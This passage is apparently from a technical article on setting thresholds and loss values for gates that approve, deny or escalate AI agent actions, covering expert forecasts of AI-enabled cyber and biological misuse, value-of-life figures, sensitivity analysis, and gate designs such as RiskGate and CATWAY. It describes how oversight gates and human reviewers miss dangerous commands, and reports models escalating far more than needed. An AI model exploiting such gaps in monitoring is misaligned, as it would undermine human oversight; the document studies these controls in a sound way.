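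One of the forecasts has already been partly checked. The median expert expected AI to provide this level of help with exploits in 2031 or 2032 (the report gives both years), and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029 or 2030. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced 181 working exploits for a set of Firefox vulnerabilities. An earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that a freely available model at this level would meet their definition, and they say the forecasts now look conservative.

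### Whether to divide the question

Dividing a risk into parts shows where experts disagree. In the worm survey, the two groups and the researchers arrived at similar totals but disagreed about which attackers would cause the damage. Some of the sharpest disagreements were about how willing states are to launch worms and how capable mid-level criminals are. Asking only for the total would have suggested a consensus. A developer who can see the separate estimates knows what to investigate and which safeguards would matter, since safeguards that stop amateurs help little if the risk comes from states.

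Krys adds that experts find narrow questions easier to think about, and that people answering a broad question may be imagining different attacks from one another. He cites older research in which splitting a question into parts improved the estimates, but notes that this finding may not apply to AI.

However, each extra factor is another number that may have no support, and errors multiply. Suppose an attack has eight steps, each with a true success probability of 80%, and an expert estimates 90% for each. No single estimate looks unreasonable, but together they give the whole attack a 43% chance of success, when the true chance is 17%. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but errors often share a cause, such as a general belief that attackers are competent.

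A detailed model can also leave out something that matters more than any of its inputs. If AI made ransomware more profitable, more criminals would take it up, and businesses would spend more on defence. SaferAI's models hold defences constant and treat the main factors as independent. An expert who answers a direct question can take these reactions into account, at least roughly. If experts agree on every step but still disagree about the total, they disagree about how the steps fit together, which the organiser chose in the model.

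It makes sense to ask the same people both kinds of question and investigate when their answers differ. GovAI's survey did this on a small scale, and the comparison exposed the inflated totals. Krys says that SaferAI would like to do it too but has lacked the time and money. Halstead and Righetti also cite forecasting research in which simple models do at least as well as complex ones when data are sparse. This favours their three inputs per attacker over SaferAI's ten factors.

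Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to decide when a model's cyber risk becomes intolerable, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In a network for phishing, the quality of AI-written messages and the number sent might both point to the number of victims. When there is new evidence about one variable, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the others.

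SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks. They can calculate the probability that a whole attack succeeds, but not how failure at one step would change the probability of another. The Berkeley proposal is for networks that combine benchmarks, attack exercises and other evidence, and update as more comes in. It uses phishing as an example and doesn't set a threshold. A fuller network also needs more probabilities, and experts have to supply them all where no data exist. A variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and each additional cause doubles the number.

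### Biological risk and the lack of known answers

Cybersecurity is a fairly good field for testing experts because an analyst could write dozens of seed questions. Attacks are common, insurers and police count some of them, and researchers can test an AI against a practice network.

There is much less to ask experts about biological weapons. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if language models had several new abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

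The forecasts are for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, but the outcome that year will probably be almost no help in judging which figure is better. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% under the lower figure and 98.5% under the higher one, so one such year shifts the odds between them by only about 1%. It would take about 190 of them to favour the lower figure by ten to one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper limit on the risk.

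Experimenters can't fill the gap by staging a realistic attack, but they can test parts of the path, such as whether novices with AI help complete harmless laboratory procedures, and use the results as seed questions. Experts' answers would show which of them understand laboratory work, but not which can judge how many people want to cause an epidemic, and the final probability depends just as much on that number.

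### Numbers in release decisions

Frontier AI companies rarely use such probabilities in their published rules. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in the safety frameworks of eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as of late 2025. Nearly all the thresholds describe in words what a model can do. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that automates entire cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind's includes "additional expected harm at severe scale" without giving an amount. None of the eight companies sets a maximum probability of harm or a maximum expected loss.

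A few frameworks contain other kinds of numbers. Meta's framework refers to vulnerabilities that would take human expert teams a month or more to find. The coding company Magic counts a model as critical if it makes certain attacks at least ten times cheaper for an expert. Another of Magic's criteria is that a talented computer science student with three months and $1 million of computing power would have "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. This criterion gives exact figures for the time and money but not for the probability, which a risk gate would need most.

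In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe the kind of statement that could support a numerical rule. A developer could say with 90% confidence that if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, the expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion. SaferAI's cyber models are a first attempt to support such statements, but the team recommends against using the models' exact numbers for decisions yet.

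Rougher numbers can already help a developer decide how to release a model. In the GovAI survey, the median respondent thought that keeping the model behind an interface with safeguards, or giving selected defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk from worms compared with unrestricted release. Individual estimates of both effects varied widely. Anterola and colleagues use a $1 billion benchmark in their model of cyber misuse. If a developer adopted it, the upper end of GovAI's estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion in added damage would count clearly against unrestricted release, while the lower end would leave the decision open.

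## Where the loss numbers come from

Experts can help estimate the probability of harm, but a gate also needs a number for how bad the harm would be. That number is usually part estimate and part value judgement. The $20,000 in the table-deletion example might consist of $6,000 for repair work, $8,000 in sales lost while the service is down, and $6,000 for inconvenience to customers. Anyone with the company's records can check the first two figures, but the third is a value judgement.

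Whether to count the $6,000 for customers can change the gate's decision. Suppose the gate can only approve or deny, and the classifier has passed the request. With the full $20,000, the gate denies, as before. Without the $6,000, approval costs $48.60 and denial costs $49.83, so the gate approves.

### Accounting records

Losses are easiest to obtain when a company already tracks them. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) describe a gate for content moderation that either accepts a language model's verdict or sends the item to a human. They calculated the cost of a review from the reviewers' time and hourly pay, and estimated the cost of an undetected error as the future business the company would lose because customers left. A review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error.

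An error therefore costs only about as much as 1.6 reviews, which seems low for a system that screens for hate and violence. The calculation includes the harm a violent video does to viewers only if it drives away a paying customer, so the figure may be an accurate estimate of the company's loss and still be far below the total harm.

Bachar and colleagues report that changing the ratio doesn't alter how their method ranks against others. This result helps a company choose a method, but the company still needs a ratio to decide how many items to escalate.

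### The price of a small risk of death

For physical harm, governments often base the loss number on willingness to pay, the amount of money people would give up to reduce a risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people consider the risk of injury and death when they choose jobs and buy products. Economists can estimate willingness to pay from these choices, for example from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs.

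Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025. It reflects what many people would pay to avoid small risks, not what a particular person's life is worth.

If a gate controls an action that could kill someone, and a false denial costs $50, this value gives a loss ratio of 284,000, so the gate should deny when the probability of death is above about 3.5 in a million. The department's figure for 2012, $9.1 million, would put the threshold at 5.5 in a million. The difference hardly matters, because few developers could measure an agent's rate of fatal errors that precisely.

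### Gambles and exchange rates

A standard gamble can compare harms that have no market price. An interviewer might ask a hospital manager to choose between a guaranteed one-hour outage of the appointment system and a gamble that might destroy a day's patient records but otherwise does no harm. The interviewer varies the probability of losing the records until the manager has no preference. If that happens at 2%, losing the records is 1/0.02, or 50, times as bad as the outage.

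The interviewer states the probability, so the answer doesn't depend on the manager's own beliefs about how often records get lost. But many people will take a bad gamble to avoid a certain loss, which makes the certain harm look worse than they would otherwise rate it. People also handle tiny probabilities badly, and a loss ratio of 100,000 would require the manager to distinguish one chance in 100,000 from one in 20,000. The interviewer can instead link several gambles with larger probabilities and multiply the results, but this also multiplies the errors.

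It is simpler to ask how many errors of one kind are as bad as one of the other. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who wouldn't do more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. The doctor would accept up to nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For the table deletion, the question would be how many harmless deletions the company would block to stop one that breaks a live service.

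Vickers and colleagues also ask how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case. To set the price of a review, a manager can similarly ask how many requests error-free reviewers should check to catch one harmful deletion. If a review costs $15 and a harmful deletion costs $20,000, the answer is up to 1,333. A manager who finds that number absurd should change one of the two amounts.

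Judgments about whether an action is safe depend on the reviewer. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and judge the same 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may disagree more or less than these simulated ones.

Turan set the losses by hand, at 50 for approving an action that should be blocked and 1 for escalating a safe one. With these numbers, escalating almost everything gave the lowest loss. Turan acknowledges that a lower ratio between the two losses would change this result. The test set also contributed to the result, because about two-thirds of its actions needed approval or blocking, probably a far larger share than in ordinary use.

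### Harms without a common unit

A gate has to approve or deny each request, and any threshold it uses implies an exchange rate between harms such as delayed requests and leaked medical records. This is true even though some people would say that no number of delays is equivalent to one leak. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* makes a related point about medicine, where the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are usually unknown and impossible to measure.

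A designer who ranks the harms still has to decide how much worse one is than another. Suppose privacy always takes priority over delay. Almost every request that involves patient data has some tiny probability of causing a leak, so the gate would deny almost all of them. To make the gate usable, the designer has to ignore probabilities below some level, such as one in a million. The gate then treats a leak as about a million times as bad as a false denial. Setting a separate limit for each type of harm still has a practical advantage, because privacy officers can judge leaks and engineers can judge outages without agreeing on how to compare the two.

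If a false approval has an infinite loss, any non-zero probability of harm makes the expected loss of approving infinite, and the gate denies everything. If denial could also lead to catastrophe, both expected losses are infinite and the formula can't compare them.

A very large finite loss is not much easier to use. With a loss of $1 trillion for a false approval and $50 for a false denial, the threshold is 5 in 100 billion. Nobody can tell from logs or expert judgement whether a request's risk is above or below that. Designers can cap the loss, but the cap is a value judgement too. With a cap of $28.4 million, a disaster that kills a thousand people counts the same as an accident that kills two. It may be better to prohibit the action, since people can then debate the prohibition without pretending to know the probability.

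### Whose losses count

A company can also cap its loss estimates without noticing. A company with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, however much damage its agent does to other people. If it calculates losses only from its own accounts, it leaves out any damage above $10 million.

A recent decision by the US Environmental Protection Agency shows how such choices change a calculation. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the agency will no longer put a monetary value on saved lives when it sets rules for fine particles and ozone. It considered its past valuations too uncertain. In an email quoted by Newsday, Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method for pricing health risks, called it "unprecedented" to value expected lives saved at zero.

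If a gate's designer leaves out a harm because it is hard to measure, the effect is the same as estimating its loss at zero. Uncertainty about the loss is a good reason to give a range instead of a single figure.

The other decision concerned children. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled the value of a statistical life for people under 18. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) withdrew that guidance and restored a single value for all ages. Neither the doubling nor the withdrawal required new evidence about how often products kill children. Viscusi had written in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for the doubling.

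A false denial by an agent gate mostly hurts the user waiting for the task, while a false approval may hurt customers or strangers. If the user sets the ratio of false-approval loss to false-denial loss, it will probably be too low for those other people.

### Reading a loss ratio back from a threshold

If nobody recorded a gate's loss ratio, an auditor can reverse the two-action rule and calculate it from the threshold t as (1 − t) / t. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, give a more general version that includes the value of correct decisions. For a gate, it is

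(value of denying a harmful action − value of approving it) / (value of approving a harmless action − value of denying it) = (1 − t) / t

The probabilities have to be calibrated. A threshold of 10% implies a ratio of 9, but if only 2% of the requests that the gate rates at 10% turn out to be harmful, the gate is applying a ratio of 49.

If the gate can escalate, the result also depends on the reviewer. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads the fields of financial documents. The rule has the same form as Shaikh's last-step threshold, with a human reviewer in place of the stronger model.

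A threshold of 91% implies that the loss from an error is 11 times the loss from a review if the reviewer is perfect. If 4% of fields are still wrong after a review, the same threshold implies a ratio of 20 to 1.

Medical researchers also use thresholds to compare tests when people disagree about the loss ratio. Their method, decision curve analysis, calculates a test's net benefit at each threshold in a plausible range. In the terms used for gates,

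net benefit = (harmful requests denied − harmless requests denied / loss ratio) / all requests

Vickers and colleagues imagine a group of men of whom 10% have high-grade prostate cancer. A test detects 40% of those cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of the other men. Multiplying the net benefit by 1,000 gives these results for 1,000 men:

| Threshold | Loss ratio | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy after a positive test | Biopsy no one |
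|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 52.6 | 35.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −125 | 17.5 | 0 |

A result of 30 is as good as finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Using the test is better than giving everyone a biopsy when the loss ratio is below 13.5, so a doctor who sets the ratio at 4 and another who sets it at 9 can agree to use it.

The same calculation works for Anthropic's classifier. If 2% of requests are harmful, following the classifier's verdict is better than approving everything or denying everything at any loss ratio from about 0.24 to 287. A team that disagrees about whether the ratio should be 20 or 200 can therefore use the classifier without settling the question. At the ratio of 400 in the table-deletion example, denying everything is better because even requests the classifier passes are too risky.

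*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends net benefit with decision curve analysis as one of the few essential to report. The range of thresholds needs a justification, since a developer could pick the range where a model looks best. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* fixes in advance its range of thresholds for escalating a case to an expert.

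### Implied costs in eight language models

When a language model decides for itself whether to ask a human, its choices imply losses even if nobody set them. *Act or Escalate?* measured these implied losses on four sets of recorded human decisions. The models had to predict whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth set, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, was an additional check.

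In the loan task, for example, a model might read that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model then made a prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different accuracies. They took the accuracy where the line crossed 50% as the model's implicit threshold.

With a perfect reviewer, the correct threshold is 1 − 1/R, where R is the cost of an error divided by the cost of an escalation. Solving for R gives the last column:

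| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None fits |

Reviewer errors don't affect these figures, because the experiment counts the human decision as correct by definition. For the last two models, the fitted line implies escalation more than half the time even when the model's prediction is certain to be right. No finite cost ratio justifies that, because escalation still has a cost when there is no error to prevent. The straight line is a crude summary, though, because some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose.

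Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. Newer models have since replaced these eight models, so the individual values matter less than how much they differ. A company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would have lowered the implied loss for an error from 11 times the loss for an escalation to about 2 times, without editing a loss table.

The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the correct threshold. This table gives the share of decisions that were right for that threshold:

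| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it also reasoned at length before answering. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better. The examples were worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt and compare the expected costs. The fine-tuned model made almost no mistakes at cost ratios from 2 to 50, even on the film data, which the training had left out.

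Without the accuracy figure, the fine-tuned model invented one, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with the invented number. At a cost ratio of 4, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were then right. Training had taught the model to apply the formula, but it couldn't supply a missing probability or show whether 4 was the right cost ratio.

### RiskGate's reward table

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe RiskGate, which blocks an agent's actions when its behaviour drifts too far from its usual pattern. A learning algorithm adjusts how much drift the gate tolerates, using these rewards for past decisions:

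| Outcome | Name in RiskGate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action blocked | True positive | +1.5 |
| Harmless action approved | True negative | +0.5 |
| Harmful action approved | False negative | −1.0 |
| Harmless action blocked | False positive | −2.0 |

Marín and Chaudhary call the design conservative. They would rather overestimate risk and accept some false positives than accept safety violations, and they say that the rewards of −2 for a false positive and −1 for a false negative formalise this preference. But their table defines a false positive as a "spurious block (most penalised)" and a false negative as a missed anomaly. The penalty for blocking a harmless action is therefore twice the penalty for approving a harmful one, which contradicts their stated aim. The rewards would make sense if "false positive" meant a harmful action that the gate let through.

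With these two penalties alone, the gate should block only when the probability of harm is above 67%. The rewards for correct decisions lower this threshold. Blocking instead of approving raises the reward by 2.5 for a harmful action (from −1 to +1.5) and reduces it by 2.5 for a harmless one (from +0.5 to −2). The formula of Millard and colleagues therefore gives a loss ratio of 1 and a threshold of 50%.

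So the full table is neutral rather than conservative, which conflicts with the paper's later claim that the cost of missed fraud "vastly exceeds" the cost of blocking legitimate transactions. Even swapping the two penalties would raise the loss ratio only to 2.3 and lower the threshold to 30%, while a threshold of 1% would require a ratio of 99.

A heavy penalty for false denials could be reasonable for other purposes. In one of the paper's examples, a gate for loan applications blocks members of a minority more and more often, and an automatic safeguard responds by raising the penalty for false positives (false denials) relative to false negatives. The paper calls this a tightening, but by itself the change favors blocking less.

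RiskGate also has fixed rules, and its automatic safeguards are supposed to only tighten its thresholds, so the whole system may still be cautious. Marín and Chaudhary report no measured error rates, so it is unclear how much the rewards affect its decisions.

### Learning from approvals

A designer can also have the gate learn from a supervisor's decisions instead of using a loss table. In *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, Ou (2026) proposes a gate that predicts whether the supervisor would approve an action, based on past answers about similar ones. For example, if the supervisor has let the agent write files to one folder, the predicted chance of approval rises for a similar folder. The gate approves the action if this chance is above a high cut-off, denies it if the chance is below a low one, and otherwise asks the supervisor.

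Ou tested the gate on a simulated supervisor whose tolerance for risk changed over time. In the validation phase, the gate decided 68% of the actions without escalating them, and 97.3% of those decisions were correct by the simulated supervisor's standard. Over the whole scored part of the simulation, it escalated 508 times, compared with 940 if it had escalated everything.

The gate learns which actions are acceptable but does not learn a separate loss, because an approval looks the same whether harm is unlikely or a backup would make it easy to repair. If the company later stops making backups, the designer of a gate with an explicit loss table can change one number. The learned gate may keep approving deletions, because it stops sending actions to the supervisor once it can predict the answer with high confidence. Ou found that a sudden change in the supervisor's tolerance can go undetected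 for this reason.

Ou presents the method as an alternative to thresholds set by hand, but the simulation still needed two cut-offs. Ou tuned them under a limit on how often the gate could approve something the supervisor would refuse. Somebody has to choose that limit, which takes the same judgement as choosing a loss ratio.

A gate trained on a supervisor's approvals also learns the supervisor's mistakes. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the planted dangerous commands, so a gate trained on their answers would learn to approve such commands without human review.

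## Sensitivity analysis of priors and losses

A designer may have a prior from experts and a loss figure from records and value judgements without knowing whether the gate's decisions depend on them. Sensitivity analysis tests this by changing the inputs and recalculating the decisions. If every reasonable value leads to the same decision, nobody has to settle which one is right.

In this version of the table deletion example, the gate can only approve or deny. The classifier has passed the request, and a false denial costs $50. The designer's best guesses are a prior of 0.2% and a false-approval loss of $20,000, but each could be off by a factor of four in either direction. The prior therefore ranges from 0.05% to 0.8%, and the loss from $5,000 to $80,000.

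### Changing one input at a time

The most common method changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their best guesses. The first three rows below use this method with the upper end of each of the two ranges. Denial costs about $50 in every row.

| Prior | Loss from a false approval | Expected loss from approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $20,000 | $6.84 | Approve |
| 0.8% | $20,000 | $27.49 | Approve |
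| 0.2% | $80,000 | $27.35 | Approve |
| 0.8% | $80,000 | $109.97 | Deny |

The decision is not robust, but only the fourth row, which raises the prior and the loss together, shows this. A designer who stopped after three rows would report that the decision is robust, since lower values only make approval cheaper. Adding up the two separate increases would also suggest that it is robust, because the sum predicts an expected loss of $48, just below the cost of denial. The actual expected loss is $110 because the gate multiplies the prior by the loss, so raising the prior adds four times as much expected loss when the loss is four times as large.

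Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 papers on real options, which are models that value a company's freedom to delay or change an investment. In 66% of the papers, the researchers changed one input at a time, and in 22% they changed two. Only four papers varied all the inputs together and measured how much each one mattered. Kozlova and Yeomans give quantity times price as the simplest case in which changing one input at a time gives the wrong result.

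### The dispute over one-at-a-time analysis

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni used geometry to argue against changing one input at a time. The ranges of three inputs can be drawn as the edges of a cube, with the best guesses at the centre. Changing one input at a time can reach the middle of a face but never a corner, so every tested point lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills a quarter of one percent of the space.

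*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers and found that 42% of the sensitivity analyses changed one input at a time, although only about 7% of the models were clearly linear. Changing one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, because each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others.

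The geometry measures how much of the space an analyst leaves unexplored, and some of that space may be unimportant. In the deletion example, the unexplored part matters because every combination that leads to denial is in the corner where both inputs are high.

Defenders of varying one input at a time point to its clarity. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) notes that if only one input has changed, that input must have caused any change in the result. *One size does not fit all*, a guide to simulations of many interacting agents, argues that simple methods may be enough for abstract, exploratory models. But a gate that decides on real deletions is not exploratory, and its formula takes almost no time to compute, so its designer has little reason to stop at varying one input at a time.

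*A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) detects interactions by changing inputs one at a time, first from the best guesses and then from the opposite corner, where every input has been changed. In the deletion example, raising the prior from the best guesses adds $20.65 to the expected loss from approval. Lowering it from the corner where both the prior and the loss are high removes $82.62. The difference of about $62 is the interaction between the two inputs. With ten inputs, the method takes 22 calculations. It can miss interactions that cancel out when raising an input sometimes increases the result and sometimes reduces it, but the expected loss from approval rises steadily with both the prior and the loss.

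### Finding the break-even value

A designer can calculate how far an input would have to move to flip the decision, without first choosing a range for it. The gate starts denying at a prior of 1.44% if the loss is held at $20,000, and at a loss of about $146,000 if the prior is held at 0.2%. An expert who can't choose between 0.1% and 0.4% may still be confident that the prior is below 1.44%.

Each break-even value depends on the other input. If the loss is $80,000, the break-even prior drops to 0.36%, well inside the designer's range. Reporting only 1.44% would therefore repeat the mistake made in the first three rows.

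Since the two-action rule multiplies its inputs, the designer can state the margin as a single factor. The gate approves until the product of prior odds and loss ratio reaches 7.3 times its best-guess value. One input can therefore be too low by a factor of 7.3, or each by a factor of 2.7, before the decision changes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is linear, so one-at-a-time analysis works. Logarithms don't help with a gate that adds up the losses from several kinds of harm.

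### Varying all the inputs together

In a global analysis, a Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs at once and records the gate's decision for each draw. The designer must first choose a probability distribution over each input's range. If the distributions are log-uniform, so that the loss is as likely to be between $5,000 and $10,000 as between $40,000 and $80,000, the gate denies in about 4% of the draws.

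Variance-based indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divide the variation in the result among the inputs. The first-order index of an input X, for a result Y, is

variance of (the average of Y at each value of X) / total variance of Y

The first-order index of an input X is the share of the variance that fixing X would remove on average. The total index also counts X's interactions with other inputs. For the decision to approve or deny, the prior and the loss each have a first-order index of about 15.5%, and the remaining 69% of the variance comes from their interaction.

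These percentages depend on which result the designer analyses. For approval's expected loss in dollars, the prior and the loss account for 39% each and the interaction for only 22%. Analysing the decision is more useful for a gate, because a change in expected loss from $7 to $27 has no consequences if the gate approves either way.

Kozlova and Yeomans also describe Monte Carlo filtering, which suits outcomes that take only two values. The analyst sorts the draws by outcome and compares the inputs that produced each group. Here every denial has a prior above about 0.36% and a loss above about $36,000. This result is easier to use than an index because it shows the designer which combination of priors and losses to investigate.

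### Using a set of priors

The global analysis needed a distribution over each range, and the designer may have no basis for choosing one. Robust Bayesian analysis does not require these distributions. The designer specifies a set of acceptable priors, without weighting them, and calculates the lowest and highest expected loss across the set. *Affine Gateaux Differentials and the von Mises Statistical Calculus* (2024) offers methods for finding these bounds when the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

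For priors from 0.05% to 0.8% and a loss of $20,000, the expected loss from approval ranges from $1.71 to $27.49, so the gate approves under every prior in the set. If the loss can also vary, the range widens to $0.43–$110, and the gate approves for some combinations of prior and loss but not others. *Asymptotic global robustness in bayesian decision theory* points out that Bayesian statisticians mostly vary the prior, although changing the loss function can alter the result drastically.

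A set of priors can also be a neighbourhood of the designer's own prior. Suppose 99% of the weight stays on the 0.2% prior and the other 1% can go to any prior, including one under which harm is certain. The probability of harm is then at most 1.2%, and the gate still approves. If 2% can go to any prior, the maximum is 2.2%, and the gate denies under the worst prior in the set. That prior gives 2% weight to the view that every deletion does harm, which nobody believes, so the denial may reflect a badly chosen set more than a fragile decision.

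*Likelihood distortion and Bayesian local robustness* (2024) contrasts this approach with local analysis, which measures the effect of extremely small changes. Local analysis is quick, but a gate's decision doesn't change until an input crosses the threshold.

### What a better estimate is worth

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision is expected to reduce the loss. At the designer's best guesses, knowing for certain whether the table is in use would save $6.84 on average, because the gate would otherwise approve the request. A $15 review therefore isn't worth buying, even from a perfect reviewer.

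One audit of the prior and the loss would apply to every such request. With the distributions from the global analysis, learning both numbers exactly is worth about 64 cents per request, so a $5,000 audit would pay for itself only if the gate handled at least 7,800 of these deletions.

Learning only the prior or only the loss has no value, because neither would change the gate's decision. Even if an audit found the highest prior, 0.8%, approval would cost about $37 on average over the possible losses, and the gate would still approve. It would also approve if an audit found the highest loss but left the prior uncertain. A designer who valued each audit separately would therefore buy neither, although the two together could be worth their price.

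### CATWAY's losses and calibration

These methods matter more in a larger gate, where nobody can see the threshold by looking at one product. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, describes a gate for robots that a language model controls. When a person gives an instruction, the gate chooses whether the robot should execute it, ask a question or refuse. It estimates the probability that the instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss:

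| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot should execute an instruction when the probability of "clear" is greater than the sum of 5 times the probability of "ambiguous", 2 times the probability of "infeasible", and 18 times the probability of "unsafe". If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it when the probability of "clear" is above 94.7%, refuse when the probability of "unsafe" is above 60%, and ask otherwise.

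Asking is worthwhile if the loss from the question itself, plus the expected loss after the answer, is below the expected loss of the better immediate action. Derner sets the loss from the question at 1. The total loss of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction corresponds to a robot that executes the instruction one time in 20 after the person insists, since 1/20 of the loss of 20 for executing it adds 1. In the tests, CATWAY asked about only three unsafe instructions and executed none of them after the person insisted. Three cases are far too few to check the one-in-20 rate.

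CATWAY prompts the language model ten times to choose which of the four conditions applies, and once to score ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression then combines the answers into the probabilities. Derner fitted the regression on 432 labelled household instructions (178 clear, 84 ambiguous, 75 infeasible and 95 unsafe) and then froze it. The tests used three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step.

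On 441 other household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 for a prompt that told the model the losses and 0.83 for one that only asked what to do. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions with any of the six model configurations. Derner picked CATWAY from 120 variants using the calibration data alone, but defined those variants and the selection rule after seeing test results, so the measured advantage may be somewhat too large.

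### The jump at 5/12

A simpler variant uses only the ten votes. If all ten are for "clear", using the vote shares as probabilities would give the other three conditions a probability of zero, so the variant adds a pseudo-count ν, a number of imaginary votes, to each condition. "Clear" then has a probability of (10 + ν) / (10 + 4ν), and each of the other three has ν / (10 + 4ν).

Leaving out the common denominator, the expected losses are:

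- execute: 5ν + 3ν + 20ν = 28ν
- ask: (10 + ν) + ν + 2ν = 10 + 4ν

Executing is better than asking when 28ν < 10 + 4ν, which means ν is below 5/12 (about 0.417). Refusing is never the best choice here. At the threshold, the gate assigns a probability of 89% to "clear" and 3.6% to "unsafe". Above it, the gate asks a question every time the model votes unanimously for "clear".

Derner fitted the pseudo-count to the household data separately for each configuration. With a reasoning step, the three values were between 0.06 and 0.13. Without one, they were 0.398 for Luna, 0.447 for Gemma and 0.562 for Haiku. Without reasoning, the vote-only gates for Gemma and Haiku therefore executed none of the clear instructions in any test set.

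The fitting procedure tried 81 possible values, and 0.398 and 0.447 are next to each other on that list. For Gemma without reasoning, the average loss at the two values was:

| Test set | Pseudo-count 0.398 | Pseudo-count 0.447 |
|---|---|---|
| Household instructions | 0.594 | 0.542 |
| New robot domains | 0.039 | 0.271 |
| TRUST-NAV | 0.106 | 0.490 |

The new domains were a production cell and an indoor delivery robot, and TRUST-NAV is an external benchmark of instructions for navigating a smart home. On the household test, 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong, so asking was a reasonable precaution. In the new domains, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes were right, so asking was unnecessary. For the four configurations below the threshold, crossing it would have raised the average loss by 0.18 to 0.24 in the new domains and by about 0.35 on TRUST-NAV.

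When Derner repeatedly resampled the calibration data and refitted Gemma's pseudo-count, the fitted value was above 5/12 in 51% of the samples. A local analysis would have missed the jump at 5/12 because the loss is nearly flat on both sides of it, but a break-even calculation finds it immediately.

The threshold depends just as much on the hand-set losses. Few people could explain why the loss for executing an unsafe instruction should be 20 rather than 18, but at 18 the threshold would be 10/22, or 0.455, and Gemma's gate would execute instructions when its votes were unanimously "clear".

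### Ten other loss matrices

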